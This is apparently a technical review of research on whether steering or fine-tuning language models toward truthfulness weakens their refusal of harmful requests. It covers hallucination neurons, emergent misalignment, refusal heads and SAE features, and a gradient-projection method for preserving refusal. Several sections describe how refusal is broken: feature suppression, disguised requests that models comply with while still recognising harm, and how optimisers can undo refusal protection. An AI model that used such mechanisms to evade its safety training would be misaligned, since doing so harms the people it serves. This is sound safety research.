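Switching off the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Both differences were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect. But the significance test compares switching the H-Neurons off with leaving them unchanged, not with the results for random neurons. If the last column also shows the effect of switching neurons off, doing so to random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the H-Neurons' effect. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, so the results don't show that accuracy simply rises or falls with that activity.

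Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as incorrect, so the fall in accuracy could reflect either more abstention or more hallucination. Under the over-compliance account, suppressing these neurons should make the model more willing to admit ignorance, which this scoring would record as a loss. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that suppressing them makes a model more truthful.

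Under the same rule, some responses labelled as hallucinated may have been refusals, so the detector may partly detect abstention. Kazei checked for a similar problem in Llama 3.2 3B, using a probe that treated wrong answers and refusals as one class. Removing the refusals cut the probe's advantage over methods that see only the prompt from 24.9 to 20.8 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Most of the signal in that model therefore reflected whether an attempted answer was right, and a separate signal indicated abstention.

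Cavus and colleagues did not test harmful requests, sycophancy or false premises. The evidence for the finding that matters most for the trade-off, that the same neurons affect both hallucination and harmful compliance, therefore still comes from the original study.

It is also unclear how far the neurons apply beyond short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors in six domains and five models. These averaged an AUROC of 0.783 within their own domain but only 0.563 on other domains. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But their domains included classifying the sentiment of financial text and spotting vulnerable code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even a missed bug, which is quite different from an invented birthday. Detectors transferred better between the three question-answering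 datasets that Cavus and colleagues used, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

### Training on incorrect advice

If truthfulness and safety have a common cause, training a model to give false answers might also make it less safe. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in one field at a time, such as health, law, car maintenance or maths, then asked it 44 unrelated questions (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

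Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to malicious or unethical responses in general. The model could have learned to be harmful from the examples, since much of the bad advice was harmful as well as false, such as telling people never to see a doctor. But the effect was similar in all the advice fields, including mathematics, where a false explanation of a method is not obviously harmful.

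Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, steered the original model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned responses. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Adding this feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

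Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its initial training text, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them, who also behave badly in other ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak characters and deception and weakened features related to safety.

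This evidence that truth and safety can move together is less direct than it seems, because the main misalignment score leaves out refusals. When a model refused, Wang and colleagues sampled another response, so the score measures how malicious a model's answers are, not how often it declines harmful requests. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't depend on damage to safety refusals.

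The SAE results also partly separate false answers from harmful ones. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. If both problems had a single cause, we would expect this feature, which has the strongest effect on misalignment, to make the model less accurate too. A feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Hallucination rose after any fine-tuning, whether the data was good or bad, so Wang and colleagues had to subtract this general increase in some comparisons.

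Ordinary human mistakes seem much less dangerous than these artificial examples. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong maths answers written by people, fewer than 1% of its responses were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The effect may depend on whether the examples suggest a character who gives bad answers on purpose.

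Wang and colleagues briefly trained a model on correct health advice after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. Misaligned responses fell to 0.5%, which means that true answers in one field improved behaviour in others. But training on secure code worked at least as well, so the benefit may come from good examples in general rather than from truth. Because the experiment started with a misaligned model, it also does not show that more truthful training would make a normal model refuse more harmful requests.

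### Character traits and refusal

Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, rest on a similar idea. Each is a direction for a character trait, such as hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts such vectors, defines hallucination as making up facts to appear more knowledgeable when uncertain. This definition covers confabulation but not popular misconceptions that the model repeats from its training text. A score for the trait also doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests. Tang and colleagues measured both hallucination and compliance with harmful requests after training with a hallucination vector, and compliance fell much more than hallucination did.

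The evidence from training models to be warm is more mixed. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also makes models more sycophantic, which fits the idea that eagerness to please harms truthfulness. But warmth training did not consistently reduce refusals. On a disinformation test where refusing counted as correct, it cut refusals from 67 to 12 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but raised them from 9 to 60 in Mistral Small. Training the same Llama model to be cold also cut its refusals, to 6, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning rather than warmth.

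Weakening refusal can also lower measured truthfulness. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports small but consistent drops in TruthfulQA accuracy, although it notes that many of the benchmark's questions border on subjects that models refuse to discuss.

### Successive released models

Companies want their models to become both more truthful and safer, so successive releases might show whether this is possible in practice. Testing this would require figures for hallucination, abstention and refusal of harmful requests from the same tests for each model. System cards, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models, are a natural source, but the evidence reviewed here does not include matched figures for the companies' newest models. Released models therefore don't yet provide evidence for or against a trade-off. Gao and colleagues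 cite an older comparison, in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated in about 40% of tests that involved citing sources and GPT-4 in 28.6%, but it has no matching figures for refusal.

Even complete figures would not isolate the effect of truthfulness on refusal. A new model usually differs from the last in size, training data and safety training, and any of these could improve both scores. Suppose an old model answers 70% of factual questions correctly and refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its successor scores 80% and 95%. Steering the new model to 85% accuracy might still reduce its refusals to 80%. Testing for that trade-off requires changing truthfulness within one model while holding the rest of its training fixed.

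## Do hallucination and refusal share internal components?

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that truthfulness steering weakens refusal because some attention heads contribute to both hallucination and refusal. In their account, changing these heads to reduce wrong answers also reduces refusals. They looked for such heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by silencing heads one at a time.

### The contrastive influence score

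The model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. To score a head, Mahmoud and colleagues multiply its output by zero, or by a small fraction, and measure how far the log-probability of an answer falls. The head's influence on answer $y$ is

$$I(y) = \log P(y) - \log P_{\text{silenced}}(y)$$

They calculate this for a wrong answer and a right answer to the same question, then subtract:

$$C = I(\text{wrong}) - I(\text{right})$$

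Suppose silencing a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability from −2.0 to −3.0 and raises the right answer's from −2.5 to −2.3. The influences are 1.0 and −0.2, so the contrastive influence score is 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2. The positive score means the head makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. The wrong answer was 1.65 times as likely as the right one with the head working, and half as likely without it.

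The score is relative. If silencing another head lowered the two log-probabilities by 3 and 2, that head would score 1 even though it supports both answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for "hallucination heads", the attention heads that favour wrong answers, and for "refusal heads". Each prompt showed the model two options, A and B, and told it to reply with one letter. They used 800 TruthfulQA items to find the hallucination heads. To find the refusal heads, they used 157 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with a refusal and a harmful response as the options.

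The hallucination heads were most active in the middle and later layers. Steering the model towards truth with the rank-one hallucination direction reduced their influence and strengthened heads that favour right answers, but it also weakened the refusal heads. Mahmoud and colleagues report a "notable overlap" between the hallucination and refusal heads in the unsteered model, and conclude that this overlap is why steering raises the attack success rate.

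### Choosing a letter and refusing a request

The two-option format makes the log-probabilities easy to compare, but the model could choose the letter next to a refusal because that is the expected answer in a multiple-choice test, and still comply when it writes freely. The format could also miss important heads if safety refusal depends mainly on the first few words of a response, as Xiong and colleagues suggest. A head that makes the model start with "I cannot" would have little effect when the first token has to be A or B.

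The format alone could also produce overlap between the two groups. A head might strengthen whichever letter the model already prefers. On a harmful request, the model normally prefers the refusal, so silencing the head weakens that choice and the head counts as a refusal head. On a question where the model prefers the wrong answer, the same head counts as a hallucination head. If the model leaned towards wrong answers across the 800 items, the head would be in both groups, even though it carries no information about truth or harm.

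The choice of harmful requests is another problem. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the 157 prompts, about half of StrongREJECT, because steering with the hallucination direction had already broken refusal on them. Something that supports refusal must have weakened on these prompts, so it is hardly surprising that the refusal heads weakened. The choice may also inflate the overlap in the unsteered model, because it favours requests whose refusal depends on whatever the hallucination direction changes.

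A useful test would compare the prompts that the steered model still refused with those it stopped refusing. If shared heads cause the loss of refusal, the remaining refusals should depend more on heads that are not shared.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Any two long lists of heads will have some in common. If one list has $a$ heads and the other has $b$, and the model has $N$ in total, the average number that they share by chance is

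$$\frac{a \times b}{N}$$

Two lists of 100 heads picked at random from 1,024 would share about 10 (100 × 100 / 1,024), give or take 3. Chance could therefore easily explain 12 shared heads, but 20 would be good evidence of a real overlap.

Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how long their lists are or how many heads the lists would share by chance. They must have found at least 20 shared heads, because they used the top 20 in a further test. But two random lists of 143 heads, drawn from the model's 1,024, would share about 20. Two random lists that each contained half of the model's heads would share about 256. The lists could be that long if any score on the right side of zero was enough for inclusion.

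Even this baseline may be too low. Hallucination heads are concentrated in the middle and later layers, and refusal heads may be too. If both lists of 100 came from the same 16 layers, the expected overlap would double to about 20. Some heads may also matter for almost any task, so it would help to compare the refusal list with a list for an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. The overlap with hallucination heads supports the explanation only if it is clearly larger than the overlap with that list.

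### Silencing the shared heads

In a further test, Mahmoud and colleagues patched the activations of the top 20 shared heads in the unsteered model and increased the relative contribution of non-refusal heads. The attack success rate rose significantly. They take this to confirm that the overlap links truthfulness to refusal.

The result shows that these heads help the model refuse, but the researchers selected them on that basis. Silencing heads that contribute to refusal should weaken refusal whether or not they also contribute to hallucination. The experiment lacks a comparison with 20 refusal heads outside the overlap. If silencing those raised the ASR just as much, the shared heads' connection with hallucination would be irrelevant to the increase. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 20 random heads, which would show how much of the increase comes from general disruption.

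If the 20 heads promote wrong answers, silencing them should also raise accuracy on TruthfulQA. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report testing this. An increase in ASR without any gain in accuracy would suggest that the heads matter for refusal and that their hallucination scores mean little.

Single-head scores can also miss heads. If either of two heads is enough to make the model refuse, silencing just one changes nothing, so both score zero and neither appears on the list. The measured overlap could therefore be too small as well as too large.

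### One head can carry several features

Even if the overlap is real, hallucination and refusal may not be hard to separate, because each head in this model outputs 128 numbers and can write along many directions. In a toy head with two outputs, the first could promote refusal and the second could promote wrong answers. If the output is (3, 2), silencing the head gives (0, 0) and removes both effects. Setting only the second number to zero gives (3, 0), which leaves refusal intact.

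Mahmoud and colleagues accept that heads carry several kinds of information, so they use an SAE to choose what to protect during fine-tuning. But if the features inside shared heads are fully separate, steering along a pure hallucination direction shouldn't affect refusal, and the overlap in heads doesn't explain the trade-off. If the features are thoroughly mixed, an SAE can't isolate refusal. Their account requires something in between, such as directions that partly overlap, or a hallucination direction that also contains some refusal. In that case, a more precise direction should do less damage to refusal.

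### Harm features and refusal features

SAE studies of safety refusal have found some separable parts, although they looked at the residual stream instead of individual heads. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) searched the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and changing these affected refusal much more than changing the features found in only some categories. Yeo and colleagues call the shared features "refusal" features and the others "harm" features.

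The harm features seem to activate the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%.

Disguised requests pull the two groups apart. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests with innocent-looking wording and compared them with plain versions that the models refused. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised versions:

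| Model and response to the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, refused | 10% | 5% |

When Llama complied with disguised harmful requests, its refusal features were much weaker but its harm features had hardly changed. A linear probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests also still classified as harmful about 97% of the disguised requests that Llama answered. So a model can apparently represent a request as harmful and comply anyway.

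The groups are named according to how widely their features are shared, so the names may be wrong for some features. For example, a feature for danger in general would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues did not look for hallucination features. Their results suggest that truthfulness steering could weaken refusal in at least two ways, by making the model worse at recognising harm or by making it less likely to refuse when it does recognise harm. Measuring both groups of features before and after steering would show which of these happens.

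### A common core for different refusals

Alternatively, the shared component may have more to do with declining than with hallucination. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that models should decline or tend to decline in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some were harmful, while others asked for something the model can't do, lacked necessary information or had no definite answer. They computed a separate direction for each set by subtracting averages.

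In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along them had much the same effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, ten of the eleven directions raised refusal to at least 88% for harmful prompts and 85% for harmless ones. The researchers had balanced the test so that both rates started at 50%. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, one made the model emphasise that it isn't human, and another made it briefly express confusion.

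The SAE analysis suggested that this was because a small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to one or a few kinds. The kinds of refusal were not identical, though. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusal, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had declined for other reasons.

A shared core could explain Mahmoud and colleagues' results without any overlap between hallucination and refusal, if steering towards a higher TruthfulQA score just makes the model less likely to decline. The high cosine similarities that Son and colleagues found between knowledge refusal and safety refusal also suggest a shared core. However, the non-safety prompts in Joad and colleagues' study are mostly about missing abilities or unclear questions, not facts that the model never learned.

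### Is there a hallucination feature to share?

Kazei searched for features of both knowledge refusal and confabulation in Qwen3-1.7B, using an SAE with 32,768 features. One feature was active on all 147 of the model's knowledge refusals and on 49% of its 402 wrong answers. Strengthening this feature made the model start with words typical of its refusals on all 30 questions tested, but it often went on to answer anyway.

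Kazei found nothing comparable for wrong answers. The features that best distinguished them from refusals responded to topics, phrasing and answer format. Kazei concludes that this model confabulates when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. This is the opposite of the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining is the default. The difference may come from training after the initial stage, since Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly.

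The search covered one SAE at one layer, and that SAE's reconstructions captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed a confabulation feature. Chen and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 9B that were active during particular kinds of error. Still, if confabulation has no component of its own, it can't share one with refusal. The heads that Mahmoud and colleagues found may do something else, such as retrieving the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

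Mahmoud and colleagues make the broader claim that overly aggressive safety training can suppress a model's knowledge. If refusal hides knowledge, weakening it should produce more correct answers. When Kazei steered the model strongly away from knowledge refusal, it gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had previously declined and right answers to few, if any. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the declined questions all concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model probably didn't know the answers. Kazei did not test whether the knowledge-refusal direction overlaps with the one for safety refusal.

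### Backup features

Refusal also seems to have backup mechanisms. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of SAE features that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B need to refuse 861 harmful prompts. Of the features they found, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

Suppressing the full sets of features stopped refusal on about 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama, while suppressing only the active ones stopped it on 12% and 43%. Apparently, some inactive features become active when others are suppressed, and they restore the refusal. Suppressing equal numbers of random active features stopped refusal on only five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

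Backup refusal features would fit the dose table for the hallucination direction, where refusal held up under weak steering and then failed quickly as steering increased, but so would a simple threshold. Backups also make it harder to protect refusal features, because a search for features that are active during normal refusals will miss the dormant ones.

Some of the apparent backups in Llama may be side effects of suppressing many features at once. When the other features were suppressed, about 74% of the dormant ones became active on special tokens, and nearly all of these features were active on the marker that begins the text. Yeo and colleagues left this marker out of their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, they found, uninformative.

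The features are also hard to interpret. Many had descriptions about punctuation or programming, and when human annotators assigned features to categories of harm, their labels matched those based on the features' activity only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so another SAE might give a rather different list of refusal features for the same model.

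### Strengthening refusal features

If refusal and truthfulness compete for the same components, strengthening refusal should make a model less truthful. An early SAE study seems to show this. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at a high strength. They also tried a system prompt that told the unsteered model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics:

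| Condition | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 60.1% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 53.8% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher steering strength, accuracy fell by 11 points on TruthfulQA, 33 on MMLU and 47 on GSM8K. A conflict specific to truthfulness would not explain why the model became so much worse at mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these benchmarks, so the model wasn't losing points by declining to answer. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far too often.

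Repeating the experiment with a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, sometimes reduced accuracy even further. In one answer, the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to an unnatural strength, whatever the feature represents.

The safety prompt raised refusal of unsafe requests by 11 points without lowering the TruthfulQA score, although the model also refused three times as many safe prompts.

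## How subspace orthogonalization is meant to protect refusal

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its safety refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the original Llama 2 7B chat model to separate harmful prompts paired with safe responses from harmless material. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same probes' accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. They conclude that fine-tuning had changed the activations that normally lead to a refusal.

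Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to the shared attention heads that they also blame for the effects of steering. They argue that training on a new task weakens refusal along with the heads that promote wrong answers. They cite other researchers who blame the training settings, or a conflict between the gradients for the new task and those for safety.

Their remedy restricts what training can change in the model and leaves the training data as it is. They look for directions that carry refusal, then remove the part of each training update that lies along them. This is meant to preserve refusal while the model learns something else. The method does not steer the model towards truth or use the rank-one hallucination direction from their steering experiments, so any gain in truthfulness has to come from the fine-tuning.

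### Choosing the features to protect

Mahmoud and colleagues choose the refusal features before fine-tuning starts:

1. They find the attention heads that contribute both to refusals and to wrong answers on the new task.
2. They train an SAE on attention outputs, using a billion tokens of text.
3. They take about 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, with the refusals that the model gave, and list the SAE features that contribute most to those refusals.
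4. They make a second list from 500 questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, after replacing each correct answer with a wrong option picked at random.
5. They drop every feature that is on both lists and keep the remaining refusal features.

About 90% of the SAE's training text comes from web pages and 10% from chat conversations. The SAE limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising their strength. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of tokens, at an average of 80 per token. For a batch of 100 tokens, it would keep 8,000 in total, so one token could have 120 active features and another only 40.

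The SAE takes as input the heads' outputs just before a matrix called the output projection mixes them. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this input is 4,096 numbers per token, and each number still belongs to a known head, so features can be connected with the shared heads. Mahmoud and colleagues write that they pass the shared heads' activations through the SAE, but they don't explain how. They could set the other heads' numbers to zero, but the SAE would not have been trained on inputs like that, so its features might behave differently.

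The scoring method is also missing. An appendix calls it gradient-based attribution and refers to the paper's fifth section for a description, which that section does not contain. In its usual form, such a method estimates each feature's effect as

$$a_i = f_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $m$ is some measure of the behaviour. If a feature has strength 2, and raising it slightly increases $m$ at a rate of 0.3 per unit, its estimated effect is 0.6. The choice of $m$ matters. Using the log-probability of the whole refusal could give a different list from using only its first word, and the paper does not say which measure it used.

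The wrong answers are also a problem, because they are random replacements. If a question asks where to hang a wet coat, the replacement might be "in the oven". A model would probably never give this answer, so the features that support it may have little to do with the errors the model actually makes. They may have even less to do with invented birthdays or with the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which Mahmoud and colleagues used to find their hallucination direction. The SAE therefore separates refusal from a different kind of "hallucination" than the one in their steering experiments.

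The refusal list could also be too broad. All the prompts behind it are harmful, so it could include features that recognise harm or respond to violent subjects, as well as those that make the model decline. Protecting the harm features might be useful, since Yeo and colleagues found that they help to activate refusal features. But a feature for weapons in general would also be on the list, and there might be good reason to change it when training a model on military history.

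### Subtracting the refusal component

During training, a gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and the optimiser moves the weights the opposite way. Li, Si and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect even harmless data to produce gradients that affect safety. They assume that a part of a layer's weights, $W_s$, responds most to harmful prompts. If harmless training prompts activate this part with a strength above $\gamma$, then the layer's gradient $G$ satisfies

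$$\lVert W_s\, G^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert_F > \gamma\, \sigma_{\min}$$

The left side measures the overlap between the gradient and the safety weights. The number $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the gradient at the layer's output, which measures the gradient's size in its weakest direction. When $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero, the overlap can't be zero, so ordinary training disturbs the safety weights. But $\sigma_{\min}$ can be very close to zero for a large matrix, and then we can't judge much from the inequality about how serious the disturbance is.

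To remove the overlap, Mahmoud and colleagues first turn the refusal features into an orthonormal basis, a set of directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. They use QR decomposition, a standard procedure that factors a matrix as

$$F = QR$$

The columns of $F$ are the feature directions, presumably taken from the SAE's decoder. The columns of $Q$ are the basis and span the same space. $R$ holds the coefficients that combine the columns of $Q$ into the original feature directions.

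This step is necessary because SAE features usually aren't at right angles. Take two refusal features, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the gradient (1, 0, 2). The features span the plane of the first two coordinates, so the correct result is (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the gradient's component along each feature separately gives

$$(1, 0, 2) - 1\,(1, 0, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (-0.36, -0.48, 2)$$

which still has a part in the plane, because the subtraction counts the features' overlap twice. QR decomposition replaces the second feature with (0, 1, 0), up to sign, and the same subtraction then gives (0, 0, 2).

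With the basis in place, the projection of a gradient $g$ onto the refusal subspace is $QQ^{\mathsf{T}}g$, and training uses what is left:

$$g^{\perp} = g - QQ^{\mathsf{T}}g$$

Suppose there is a single refusal direction, (1, 1)/√2, and the gradient is (3, 1). Their dot product is 4/√2, and multiplying this by the direction gives a projection of (2, 2). The permitted update is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), which is at right angles to the refusal direction. The model can still learn from this example, but only through changes that don't affect refusal.

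### What this guarantees

The protection is exact in a simple case. Suppose a layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, and the refusal features are directions in the space of its outputs. If training projects every column of the gradient, then no step writes anything into the refusal subspace, and neither does the total change $\Delta W$. In symbols, $Q^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta W = 0$, so

$$Q^{\mathsf{T}}(W + \Delta W)\,x = Q^{\mathsf{T}}Wx + Q^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta W\,x = Q^{\mathsf{T}}Wx$$

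Training does not change the refusal component of the output for any input, harmful or harmless, no matter how many steps it runs.

Orthogonalization also works for LoRA, where the weight change is $BA$ and $B$ normally starts at zero. Every output of $BA$ is a combination of the columns of $B$, so it is enough to project the updates to $B$ and let $A$ train freely. For example, if $B$ is the column (1, −1) and $A$ is the row (2, 1), an input of (1, 3) gives $Ax$ = 5 and changes the output by (5, −5), which has no component along (1, 1)/√2.

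Keeping the refusal component unchanged does not guarantee that the model will still refuse. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes safe fine-tuning as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the model should do well on the new task while its attack success rate stays low. The projection replaces this behavioural constraint with a geometric one. The two constraints are equivalent only if the protected features account for refusal, and a list built from normal refusals could miss the dormant backup features that Prakash and colleagues found. Later layers could also learn to respond differently to an unchanged refusal component.

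### How the optimiser can undo the projection

The guarantee also assumes that the weights move along the projected gradient. Mahmoud and colleagues train with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately. It divides the coordinate by a running estimate of how large its gradients have recently been, so that weights with small gradients still make progress. Suppose this estimate is 1 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second. The permitted update (1, −1) then becomes (1, −0.5), which is no longer at right angles to the refusal direction:

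| Stage | Vector | Component along refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | (3, 1) | 2.83 |
| After projection | (1, −1) | 0 |
| After rescaling by AdamW | (1, −0.5) | 0.35 |
| After a second projection | (0.75, −0.75) | 0 |

A simple solution, shown in the last row, is to project the step after AdamW has rescaled it. Mahmoud and colleagues write only that they apply the update using the projected gradient, which suggests that they project before the rescaling. If so, most steps would still change refusal to some extent. These changes could cancel out or add up over a training run, depending on whether they tend to point the same way.

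AdamW's other operations don't introduce a refusal component. The optimizer averages gradients over recent steps, and an average of vectors at right angles to the refusal subspace is also at right angles to it. It also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which can't give $B$ a refusal component if it had none.

### Changes that arrive from elsewhere in the model

The equation compares the layer's output before and after training for the same input. But fine-tuning normally changes many layers at once, so later layers receive different inputs. If the input changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the refusal component becomes

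$$Q^{\mathsf{T}}(W + \Delta W)(x + \delta) = Q^{\mathsf{T}}Wx + Q^{\mathsf{T}}W\delta$$

The new term contains the original weights $W$, which the projection doesn't affect. For example, suppose a layer's refusal component is $x_1 + 2x_2$, so an input of (2, 1) gives 4. If training an earlier layer changes the input to (2, 0.5), the component falls to 3, even though the later layer's own update added nothing to the refusal subspace. Projecting the earlier layer's updates helps only if its protected directions include whatever the later layer uses to compute refusal.

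Fine-tuning can also change the refusal component through attention. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can attend to. Suppose a harmful word has a value with refusal component 5, and a neutral word has one with component 1. If the head gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its output has a refusal component of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If fine-tuning swaps the weights, so that the head attends mostly to the neutral word, the component drops to 1.8, although neither value has changed.

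### From attention features to query and value weights

The attention route matters because Mahmoud and colleagues attach rank-8 LoRAs to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The value matrix computes the vectors that a head averages, and the query matrix helps determine the weights in that average. Neither matrix produces the attention output on which they trained the SAE, so the simple guarantee does not apply directly.

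The paper doesn't explain how directions in the attention output constrain the gradients of these weights, and the sizes don't all match. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an SAE direction has 4,096 numbers, but the value matrix outputs only 1,024 because groups of four heads share the same values. The query matrix does output 4,096 numbers, but a refusal direction in the attention output has no particular meaning among queries. A program could subtract it from the query gradients without an error and still fail to protect refusal.

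Mahmoud and colleagues may instead have projected the gradient at the attention output. Training computes gradients backwards through the model, so it reaches this output before the query or value weights. The sizes would match at that point, and removing the refusal component there would affect the updates to both matrices. The loss would then no longer push the attention output along refusal directions. But this would not give an exact guarantee, because a change to the queries that helps with the new task could still reduce attention to a harmful word.

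Protecting refusal features exactly in the value matrix would greatly restrict how the matrix can change. Each group of four heads shares a block of 128 outputs, and a refusal feature can point in a different direction in each head. Preserving the feature under every possible attention pattern can therefore put four separate constraints on the block. At that rate, 32 features would use up all 128 dimensions, and the block could not change at all. Features that involve only a few heads would restrict the block less.

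Mahmoud and colleagues don't state how many refusal features they protect. In a control experiment they use 100 random features per layer, which suggests they protect about that many. Their models learned the new task, so the actual constraint must be looser than one that exactly protects values spread over all the heads.

### What happens to features that serve both purposes

The method drops features that are on both lists from the refusal subspace, so a feature that contributes to both refusal and wrong answers gets no protection. Fine-tuning can weaken it, and refusal may weaken with it. Keeping the feature in the subspace would make refusal safer, but training could no longer reduce wrong answers by changing the feature's direction.

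The method therefore avoids a trade-off only to the extent that features unrelated to hallucination are enough to preserve refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how many features they dropped. If few were on both lists, that would suggest the remaining features are enough, although the randomly chosen wrong answers make the second list a poor test of this.

Two features can also interfere when each is on only one list. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the direction that promotes wrong answers is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If a fine-tuning update would move the activation one unit along the second direction, orthogonalization removes the refusal component and leaves (0, 0.8). This moves the activation only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 units along the direction that promotes wrong answers, so over a third of the intended change is lost even though the features are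 separate entries in the dictionary.

The projection should interfere much less with learning an unrelated task. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average 100/4,096, or about 2.4%, of its squared length in any given subspace of 100 dimensions, so the projection would hardly affect a gradient that resembled one. It becomes a serious restriction when the task's gradients tend to point into the refusal subspace, which is also when an unprotected model would lose most of its refusals.

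Some evidence suggests that safety can occupy its own part of a model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the changes that safety training makes to a model's weights with the main directions of those weights. When the safety training used LoRA, the similarity was typically below 0.1, where zero means the two are at right angles. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it was generally above 0.4. This suggests that separate safety directions are possible, but does not show that a given model has them. Meta presumably used full fine-tuning, the method with more overlap, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals. The comparison also covers only weights, so it does not show whether SAE features for refusal and hallucination overlap.

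### Related methods

**Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT)**, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues published in 2025, is a similar method, and Mahmoud and colleagues copied its SAE configuration. CAFT identifies directions for unwanted concepts and removes them from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can't rely on them as it learns. The aim is to prevent narrow training data from causing emergent misalignment. Subspace orthogonalization is instead meant to preserve refusal behavior that the model has already learned.

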